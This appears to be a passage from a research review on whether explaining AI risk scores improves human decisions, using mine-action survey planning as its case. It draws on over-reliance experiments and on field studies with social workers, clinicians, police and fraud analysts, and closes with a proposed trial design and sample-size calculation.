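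Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more than whether the AI explained its answers. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, by an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by an average effect size of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They told fake hotel reviews from real ones correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

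Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an experienced surveyor might benefit even from a mediocre risk map, while a new recruit might overrule a good map in the wrong places and make worse decisions than if they had simply followed it.

In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested people's understanding of a model separately from their accuracy in using it. They ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants and preregistered them, fixing their plans before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how it worked, while others saw a black box that made identical predictions. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who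 saw a transparent model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This is a problem for the argument that simple models let people correct errors. In an additive model, a team leader can easily subtract the effect of an accident recorded in the wrong place, but only after noticing the mistake.

Some earlier experiments had found that explanations improved decisions. As Fok and Weld point out in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), the AI in those experiments was much better than the participants, so people could have improved by trusting it blindly. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with its advice than either they or the AI did alone, but explanations didn't improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely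 to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, even when humans rather than the AI had written them.

### Making people decide first

One theory is that people rarely examine each explanation, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation improves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements to make people think.

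In one experiment, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave its reasons. Some participants saw the suggestion and reasons at once. Others had to decide first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

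These three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a mine action centre that chooses its map interface by asking staff what they like could easily choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't.

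Another drawback of forcing designs is that they also made people follow right advice less often, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations.

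Deciding first would add little time in mine action, where a survey plan already takes days to prepare. A team leader could list the places to visit from reports and local contacts, then open the risk map and revise the list, keeping the original as a record of their own judgment. If a village was on the original list and also scored high on the map, the agreement would be stronger evidence for visiting it than if the leader had seen the map first, though the list and the score might both be based on the same accident report.

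### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a different explanation for over-reliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they might gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if:

*q* × B > C

Here *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, B is the benefit of catching the error, and C is the effort of checking. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation doesn't lower C, so people have no more reason to check than before.

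They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants in total. People had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. In the main experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Solving a large maze takes a lot of effort, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is easy. When the researchers instead wrote out the same path in words ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation.

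They then made the errors obvious by changing the path's colour after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people do not follow advice they can plainly see is wrong.

Over-reliance was also lower when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, reliably checking its answer is worth an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents with the larger bonus, but only 0.2 cents with the smaller one. Few people would search a large maze for that little.

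A survey team has far more at stake, but checking can also take a lot of its time. If a task sheet gives only "event within 500 metres" as a reason, someone may need half a day to find the right report, whereas a phone call might be enough if the sheet also identifies the record and who filed it. The feature contribution is the same either way, but somebody is much more likely to check the accident when the sheet includes those details.

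### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. They compare two cases in which an AI highlights part of a text. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can see that the answer is right. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights enthusiastic phrases, the reader cannot tell whether the rest of the review is scathing.

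Their table lists 29 tests of explanations, sometimes two from the same paper. The explanation let people verify the answer in five tests, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three it also happened without the explanation.

This pattern is less clear-cut than it seems, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, there were only five successes, and explanations vary in how much they help people verify an answer. Still, their account fits the maze results and the disappointing record of feature contributions, which describe how a model reached its answer but usually don't let people tell whether the answer is right.

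Fok and Weld give two reasons why checking an AI's explanation rarely improves decisions. First, a wrong answer often comes with a plausible explanation, so people don't notice the error. Second, an answer may be right even if its explanation is bad, so a person who rejects the explanation still has to solve the problem from scratch. A bad explanation is still sometimes a useful warning. For example, a doctor should worry if an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung.

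They also show that relying on an AI only when it is right doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people see when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time without the AI would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while someone who is right 50% of the time without it would reach only 55%. Both use the AI perfectly, so the gap comes from their own skill.

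Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. This makes sense for a maze, where a valid path proves the answer however the AI found it. It works less well for a risk score, because if the explanation cites an accident that the model didn't use, the team could find that the accident report is false and still not know whether the score is wrong.

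### Checking a report about a buried hazard

A survey team can partly verify a risk score by checking a report that the explanation cites. Looking at the land isn't enough, because mines are usually buried or hidden by plants, and confirming that they are there takes technical survey.

Take the cell in the earlier example, which scored 10.6% largely because of a recorded event nearby. Assume that the score is well calibrated. Suppose also (these numbers are invented) that one such record in five is in the wrong place, and that cells with a misplaced record have a 1% chance of contamination. If *x* is the chance when the record is correct:

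0.8 × *x* + 0.2 × 1 = 10.6, so *x* = 13

Checking the accident report is more useful for catching a wrong score than for confirming a correct one. If the team confirms the accident's location, the chance of contamination rises only from 10.6% to 13%. If it finds that the accident happened elsewhere, the chance falls to 1%.

Explanations are harder to check for low scores than for high ones, and errors in low scores are the most dangerous. An explanation such as "no recorded events within 2 kilometres" gives the team no report to look up. Someone would have to ask people in the area whether accidents went unreported, which is close to doing the survey that was postponed because of the low score.

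Some experimental evidence supports citing sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers and more on its right ones when the answers came with sources. Most of the explanations described above did not have this effect. The paper warns that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help, and the equivalent on a task sheet is a record number that leads to an empty entry.

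Fok and Weld also criticize the usual measure of over-reliance, which counts advice as wrong if the outcome turns out badly. Two cells may have identical features and the same score of 11.5%, but only one contains mines. If a team leader visits both because of the score, this measure counts the reliance as right for one cell and wrong for the other, even though the leader had the same information about both. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether people follow the model in the kinds of case where it can be expected to outperform them. For a risk map, this means comparing hundreds of visits that followed the map with hundreds that followed the leaders' own judgement.

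### Easy tasks, low stakes and short exposure

Results from experiments with mazes and photographs of meals may not apply to survey teams. People can do some of these tasks easily without help, and in the maze experiments, explanations helped only when the task was hard. Planning a survey is hard, so explanations might be more useful there. But it is hard partly because nobody can see the answer. In this respect it resembles predicting whether a defendant will reoffend more than solving a maze, and explanations have mostly failed to help people make those predictions.

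The stakes in these experiments are also low, and the bonus experiment suggests that people check more carefully when they have more to gain. The experiments may therefore overstate over-reliance in the field. However, team leaders work under time pressure and get no bonus for overruling a score.

Participants often know little about the subject. In 2021 Xinru Wang and Ming Yin compared types of explanation on two tasks, predicting re-arrest and predicting what kind of forest covers a piece of land. Feature contributions were more useful for re-arrest, which people knew something about. An experienced deminer reading a risk map may have more in common with the people judging re-arrest, even though the forest task looks more like a risk map. But knowing the subject only partly protects people from error when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions,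 tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 76% for people recruited online.

The most serious objection is that participants have little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

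When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence far from definitive. Practice with feedback also may not be enough to make explanations useful, since participants in the maze experiments had such practice beforehand and the explanations still made no clear difference in the easier mazes.

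If feedback does matter, mine action is a difficult place to learn, because results arrive slowly, come mostly from high-scoring cells, and are noisy. In the invented example from earlier, 11.5% of the map's flagged cells are contaminated, so a team visiting ten independent flagged cells would find no mines about 30% of the time. With a useless map, whose flagged cells are contaminated at the regional average rate, the team would find none about 85% of the time. Ten empty visits are therefore only weak evidence that a map is useless.

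A mine action centre could speed up learning by having trainees practise on cells from districts where clearance is finished and whose data was not used to train the model. Trainees would see each cell's score and explanation, decide whether to send a team, and then learn what deminers had found there. They could work through 100 cells in an afternoon, more than three times as many decisions as in a typical experiment. The set should include low-scoring cells that turned out to be mined, since trainees would rarely find out about these from their own fieldwork.

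## What happens when working professionals are given explained risk scores?

Most participants in the experiments with mazes and meals had no special knowledge of the task. Survey staff have training, memories of earlier minefields and information that isn't in the model, so studies of people doing their own jobs should be a better guide. The participants in the studies in this section were mainly social workers, clinicians, police officers and fraud analysts, and none of the studies comes from mine action.

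### A field trial in child protection

The best evidence on risk scores in a real workplace comes from a trial that didn't explain the scores. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a child protection agency in Colorado that investigates about 30% of the reports it receives of possible abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers review the new reports, look up each family's history and agree on whom to visit.

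The researchers gave these teams a score from 1 to 20, based on a model's prediction of whether a child would enter foster care within two years. In a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children, they randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. Workers knew what kinds of records the model used, but the screen showed no reasons for individual scores.

Children whose scores were available to the teams went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046, only just significant). The agency chose different families to investigate, without investigating more overall.

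Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of cases but didn't simply visit the families with the highest scores. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation, which only the team had heard. A child with a long history could score high even if the caller described nothing that legally counts as abuse, while a clear allegation of sexual abuse could come with a low score if the child had no history. Workers were warned in training before the trial not to decide on the score alone. From the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills infer that seeing the score led teams to pay more attention to information the model lacked, such as recent changes in the family. The gains came mostly from the more complex cases.

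A survey team could be in a similar position if the risk map summarises terrain and old records while the team hears from villagers. The trial shows that professionals can benefit from an unexplained score when they know what the model leaves out. No group received explanations, so the trial can't show whether they would have helped further.

Workers also seem to have discussed only the 1–20 score, although the screen showed the predicted probability too. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care, so about six in seven such children would not be removed from home, but "15 out of 20" sounds like a much higher risk. A risk map that shows scores as ranks or colours could mislead survey staff in the same way.

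### Clinicians with good and bad advice

Studies of clinicians do test explanations, with mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases. The clinicians worked first alone, then with a model's suggested dose, and finally with that dose and the reasons for it. Their average difference from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89. The second drop, the only one that tests the explanations, was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose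 at every step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. The clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the reasons with faulty ones, made by shuffling features and contributions. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. If this holds in mine action, bad explanations will do the most harm to new staff, who also need explanations most.

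The researchers' method of producing the good explanations can also hide faults in the model. In one case, a patient's blood glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original explanation showed this rise lowering the recommended dose. The medical experts considered that unreasonable, so the researchers added a constraint to the explanation, which then showed the rise increasing the dose. The model did not change. If it had lowered the dose because of the rise, the new explanation was unfaithful and hid a fault the clinicians needed to know about. A mine action centre that asks its supplier for reasons that "make sense to deminers" could get explanations that hide faults in the same way.

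In at least one careful study, specialists who read medical images gained little from explanations. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI advice and 88.5% when the advice came with an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more favourable result with 50 dermatologists, but they judged the same images first with plain AI advice and then with explanations, so it is hard to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice.

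The most important question for a risk map is whether an explanation protects people from a bad model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. Each clinician got some predictions from an ordinary model and some from one with a systematic bias. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

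| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, and even that could be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The clinicians could have noticed the bias, because the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A survey manager who sees that a cell scores high mainly because of its rainfall may be just as likely to follow the score.

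### Police officers choosing places on a map

Two Dutch experiments are closer to survey planning because police officers had to choose a location. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired officers to pick crime hotspots for patrols. The officers read investigation notes, made an initial choice, saw a simulated AI's choice and then made their final one. Some got no explanation of the AI's choice, while others got an explanation in text, pictures or both.

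Officers who got both text and pictures reported more trust in the system, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others, but their decisions were no better. With about three officers per version, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. A follow-up with 180 members of the public also found that explanations did not help people judge when to trust the AI. Twelve of them said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they just accepted the AI's answer.

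In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied a larger sample of 124 police officers. Each read up to three scenarios, such as a cash machine robbery, and chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI recommended one of them. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place would fit professional judgement, such as the one near the highway for the robbery.

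| Average trust in the advice (1 to 7) | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fits professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

The explanations had no significant effect on trust, but officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, and they were more likely to follow advice they trusted. This is a problem for a risk map, which is most useful when it points to land that nobody would otherwise have chosen. However, the scenarios had no verified right answers, so the officers may have been sensible to doubt the unexpected advice.

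### A more realistic test of fraud analysts

Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts show how much a test's design can affect its result. The analysts review online purchases that a model finds suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), half the purchases in the sample were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the real fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Both experiments tested SHAP, LIME and a third method that also produces feature contributions.

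| Correct decisions | Half fraudulent (2021) | 15% fraudulent (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62% | 77% |
| Data and risk score | 51% | 82% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score helped and explanations added no further benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the first experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that experiment, report that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

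Accuracy is as poor a measure here as it is for rare minefields. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue, counting a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked sale as 0.8 times the price. The analysts lost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the score alone and 9.7 to 11.6% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. A mine-action trial would need a similar measure, with a much larger penalty for missed contamination.

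The score alone cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51, but adding an explanation raised it to between 58 and 67. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27 to 36% of the time with explanations, though they performed no better with explanations.

The researchers then tried explanations that listed random features, or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated this information as worse, but their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations.

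The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38 to 41% with real explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a mine-action trial should include enough contaminated cells to detect a drop of this size.

### What professionals used

The professionals' biggest advantage was probably that they knew things the model didn't, which in Colorado meant the new allegation. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that had displayed some wrong scores because of a software fault. Call workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, although the tool didn't explain either. They could look at the family's records and hear the allegation. A survey manager who sees only the map would have no other information to check it against.

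In interviews after their experiment, the fraud analysts asked for more context with the feature contributions, including whether the highlighted information was accurate and how it compared with past decisions. Their request for information about accuracy is another reason to put record numbers on a task sheet. The analysts also wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant part of the file, which might offset some of the time that explanations add.

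Training matters partly because people who don't get any will make up their own theories of how the model works. Anna Kawakami and colleagues reported in 2022 that child welfare workers in Allegheny County knew little about how their tool worked and tried to guess what drove its scores. The workers also felt pressure from their organisation over how often they disagreed with the tool. Even a good explanation won't help much if staff think overruling the score will get them into trouble.

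In 2021, Alexandra Zytek and colleagues worked with child welfare screeners to develop a set of explanations called Sibyl. The screeners found feature contributions for the individual case more useful than the other kinds they tried. Their preference can inform the design of a display, but it may not mean better decisions, since the fraud analysts also liked explanations that didn't improve theirs.

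Weather forecasters, who use maps all day, were consulted over about a year for *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025). They wanted to know how well a rainfall model performed in different kinds of rain, why it made a prediction and how reliable it was in a particular place. The equivalent for a risk map would be test results by type of terrain or conflict, and marks on land where the model does not apply. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US forecasters about how they decide which guidance to use. Interviews can show what forecasters want, but not whether having it would improve their forecasts.

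Few of these experiments gave participants feedback, so its effect is harder to study. The retired police officers learned their scores only at the end. The fraud analysts worked through the conditions in a fixed order, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually got better at ignoring the explanations. If so, a one-afternoon trial may overstate both the harm and the benefit that explanations would have over months of use.

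### How far the evidence carries over to demining

No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help mine-action staff use a risk map, though nobody appears to have searched for one thoroughly. The closest thing to a search is a literature review by Kischelewski, Cathcart and colleagues, *AI for Explosive Ordnance Detection in Clearance Operations*. They searched seven databases and kept 100 papers. Of these, 93 were about detecting individual objects and seven were about predicting risk. They describe no user experiment among them and call for research on what human operators need. But they were looking for papers that applied machine learning to real data, so they could have missed a study of users.

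Searches of preprints from 2024 onwards found no trial of explained risk scores with staff in the neighbouring fields of humanitarian work, conflict warning or emergency management, although one may have appeared elsewhere. The review *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025) describes a study in which greater transparency reduced over-reliance and improved decisions, but the review still lists building trust without causing over-reliance as an unsolved problem.

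The jobs that researchers have studied differ from survey planning in several ways.

| Job | How common is the target? | When do people learn the result? | Who decides? | Who is in danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | 2% of children removed from home during the trial | Later, mostly for families they investigate | A team | Children |
| Hospital diagnosis | Common among the patients in the study | Often within days | One clinician in the study | Patients |
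| Police patrols | Rare at any one place | Often never | One officer in the experiments | Officers and the public |
| Fraud review | 15% of reviewed purchases | Later, mostly for approved purchases | One analyst, sometimes a senior colleague | Nobody, physically |
| Survey planning | 1.6% of cells in the Antioquia data | Months or years later, mostly for high-scoring land | Team leaders, managers and the authority | Deminers and residents |

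Child protection is the closest match to mine action. Its teams choose a few visits from many reports, have information the model lacks, and rarely find out what happened in the cases they set aside. However, they decide in minutes, while a survey plan in mine action may take days, so a score that saves time looking up records might matter less there.

The biased models in the study of clinicians resemble a risk map that has learned a bad pattern. The result should worry mine-action managers, because the clinicians didn't catch the bias even though clinicians usually get faster feedback than deminers do. Fraud review is less similar to mine action, since a cardholder will usually complain about a missed fraud.

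Physical danger is the hardest difference to judge. It might make survey staff check a score more carefully than an analyst checks a purchase. It could also make them reluctant to overrule any high score, since nobody gets blamed for visiting a field that turns out to be clear. These studies provide no direct evidence for either effect, and both could be real.

### Why searched land can't show what a map missed

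If a programme surveys only the areas its risk map flags, it cannot fully evaluate the map from the results, because they leave out the most dangerous errors, which are contaminated areas the map did not flag. In the earlier invented region, the map flagged 1,112 of 10,000 cells, and 128 of the flagged cells were contaminated. The table compares that map with a much worse one.

| | Good map | Poor map |
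|---|---|---|
| Flagged cells with contamination | 128 | 128 |
| Flagged cells without contamination | 984 | 984 |
| Contaminated cells below the cut-off | 32 | 320 |
| Share of contaminated cells that the map flagged | 80% | 29% |

Teams that visited every flagged cell would find contamination in 11.5% of them with either map. Even after ten years of visiting only flagged cells, they could not tell which map they had. This problem is called selective feedback because the decision to search determines which outcomes anyone sees.

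The problem gets worse if developers retrain the model on those results. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research by Danielle Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing, in which software repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. On a risk map, each find could become a new recorded event that raises the scores of nearby cells and draws more teams there. Districts that nobody visited would produce no finds and keep their low scores.

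Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using statewide hospital records, which included children the agency never investigated. The nearest equivalent in mine action is accident records, but a year without accidents is weak evidence of a map's accuracy, because people may have stayed off the land.

A better solution is to survey some low-scoring cells chosen at random. Suppose teams survey 100 of the 8,888 cells below the cut-off and detect any contamination in them. They would find none about 70% of the time with the good map, but less than 3% of the time with the poor one. Finding none would therefore be strong evidence against the poor map. It still wouldn't show that the low-scoring land was safe, because finding no contamination in 100 cells is compatible with a contamination rate of up to about 3%, or some 260 contaminated cells.

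### A trial on land that teams have already surveyed

A mine action centre can test explanations without waiting for new surveys or putting anyone at risk. It needs municipalities where survey and clearance are finished, such as the 15 in Antioquia, because these have results for both low-scoring and high-scoring cells. Developers would keep the test municipalities out of the training data and use only records from before demining began, as in RELand's tests.

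The task could be to rank two areas at a time. A participant sees one area that proved contaminated and one that didn't, without knowing which is which, and decides where to send a team first. Guessing gives 50%, so nobody can do well by calling everything clear. The researchers would randomly assign staff to one of three groups:

- no risk map
- a risk map with scores
- the same map with explanations

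All three groups should get the same case file, with old accident reports, satellite images and any notes from interviews with villagers. Without those interviews, participants would lack the kind of outside knowledge that seems to have helped the social workers. The trial should exclude anyone who has worked in the test municipalities, since they might remember the answers.

The pairs have to include some that the model gets wrong by giving the clear area the higher score. Some of these errors should come from mistyped records, which an explanation might help staff find, and others from patterns that don't hold in the district, which an explanation probably won't reveal. To measure over-reliance, the researchers should report results separately for pairs the model got right and those it got wrong.

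#### How many people it needs

Suppose staff choose correctly 60% of the time with the map alone, and the centre wants to detect a rise to 70% with explanations. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. These conventions give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the judgements needed in each group:

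*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

That would be enough if every judgement were independent. But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes 20 judgements and the correlation between them is 0.05, the number needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group then needs about 688 judgements, or 35 people making 20 each, so three groups need 105 people. Selten and colleagues got usable answers from 124 of the roughly 400 police officers they invited. At that rate, a mine-action trial would have to invite about 340 staff. Few national programmes could do this alone, but several countries together or a large demining charity probably could. At five minutes per pair, each participant would need less than two hours.

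It would be better to draw each participant's 20 pairs from a pool of a few hundred, spread over many minefields. If everyone saw the same 20, the result might depend on a few unusual minefields, however many people took part. It would also be better to use an analysis that allows for repeated judgements of the same pair as well as by the same person. Selten and colleagues used generalised estimating equations to deal with repeated answers from each officer.

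A trial with 35 people per group could easily miss a small benefit. By the same calculation, detecting an increase in accuracy from 60% to 63% would take about 400 people per group. A small effect is quite plausible, since the neurosurgeons gained less than one percentage point from explanations. The smaller trial's estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so a result near zero would rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

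Model errors are even harder to study. If the model is wrong on 4 of each person's 20 pairs, each group makes only 140 judgements about wrong scores, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points. Adding more wrong pairs would improve the estimate, but staff might notice that the map was unusually bad and stop trusting it. The fraud experiments illustrate how an artificial mix of cases can change the result.

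A study can use fewer participants if each one judges 20 pairs with explanations and another 20 without, in random order. Differences between people then mostly cancel out, and about 17 participants would be enough to detect the rise from 60% to 70%. But someone who has just spent an hour reading explanations may think differently about a plain map, so separate groups are safer if there are enough volunteers.

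If the programme normally decides in teams, the trial should test teams. Five people who discuss a pair and agree on an answer have made one judgement, so each group would need about 35 teams, not 35 people. A compromise that would need fewer people is to test individuals first and then run a smaller exercise with teams.

The researchers should also record how long each decision takes, how confident people are, and whether they open the accident records behind a score. If they can recruit another 35 people, a fourth group could receive shuffled explanations, as in the insulin and fraud studies. If that group did as well as the one with real explanations, any benefit probably would not come from the content of the explanations.

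A desk exercise cannot reproduce the danger of fieldwork or the weeks a survey takes. If explanations did well in such an exercise, the next step would be to randomly assign districts to receive either explained or plain maps, and to survey a random sample of low-scoring cells in both groups.
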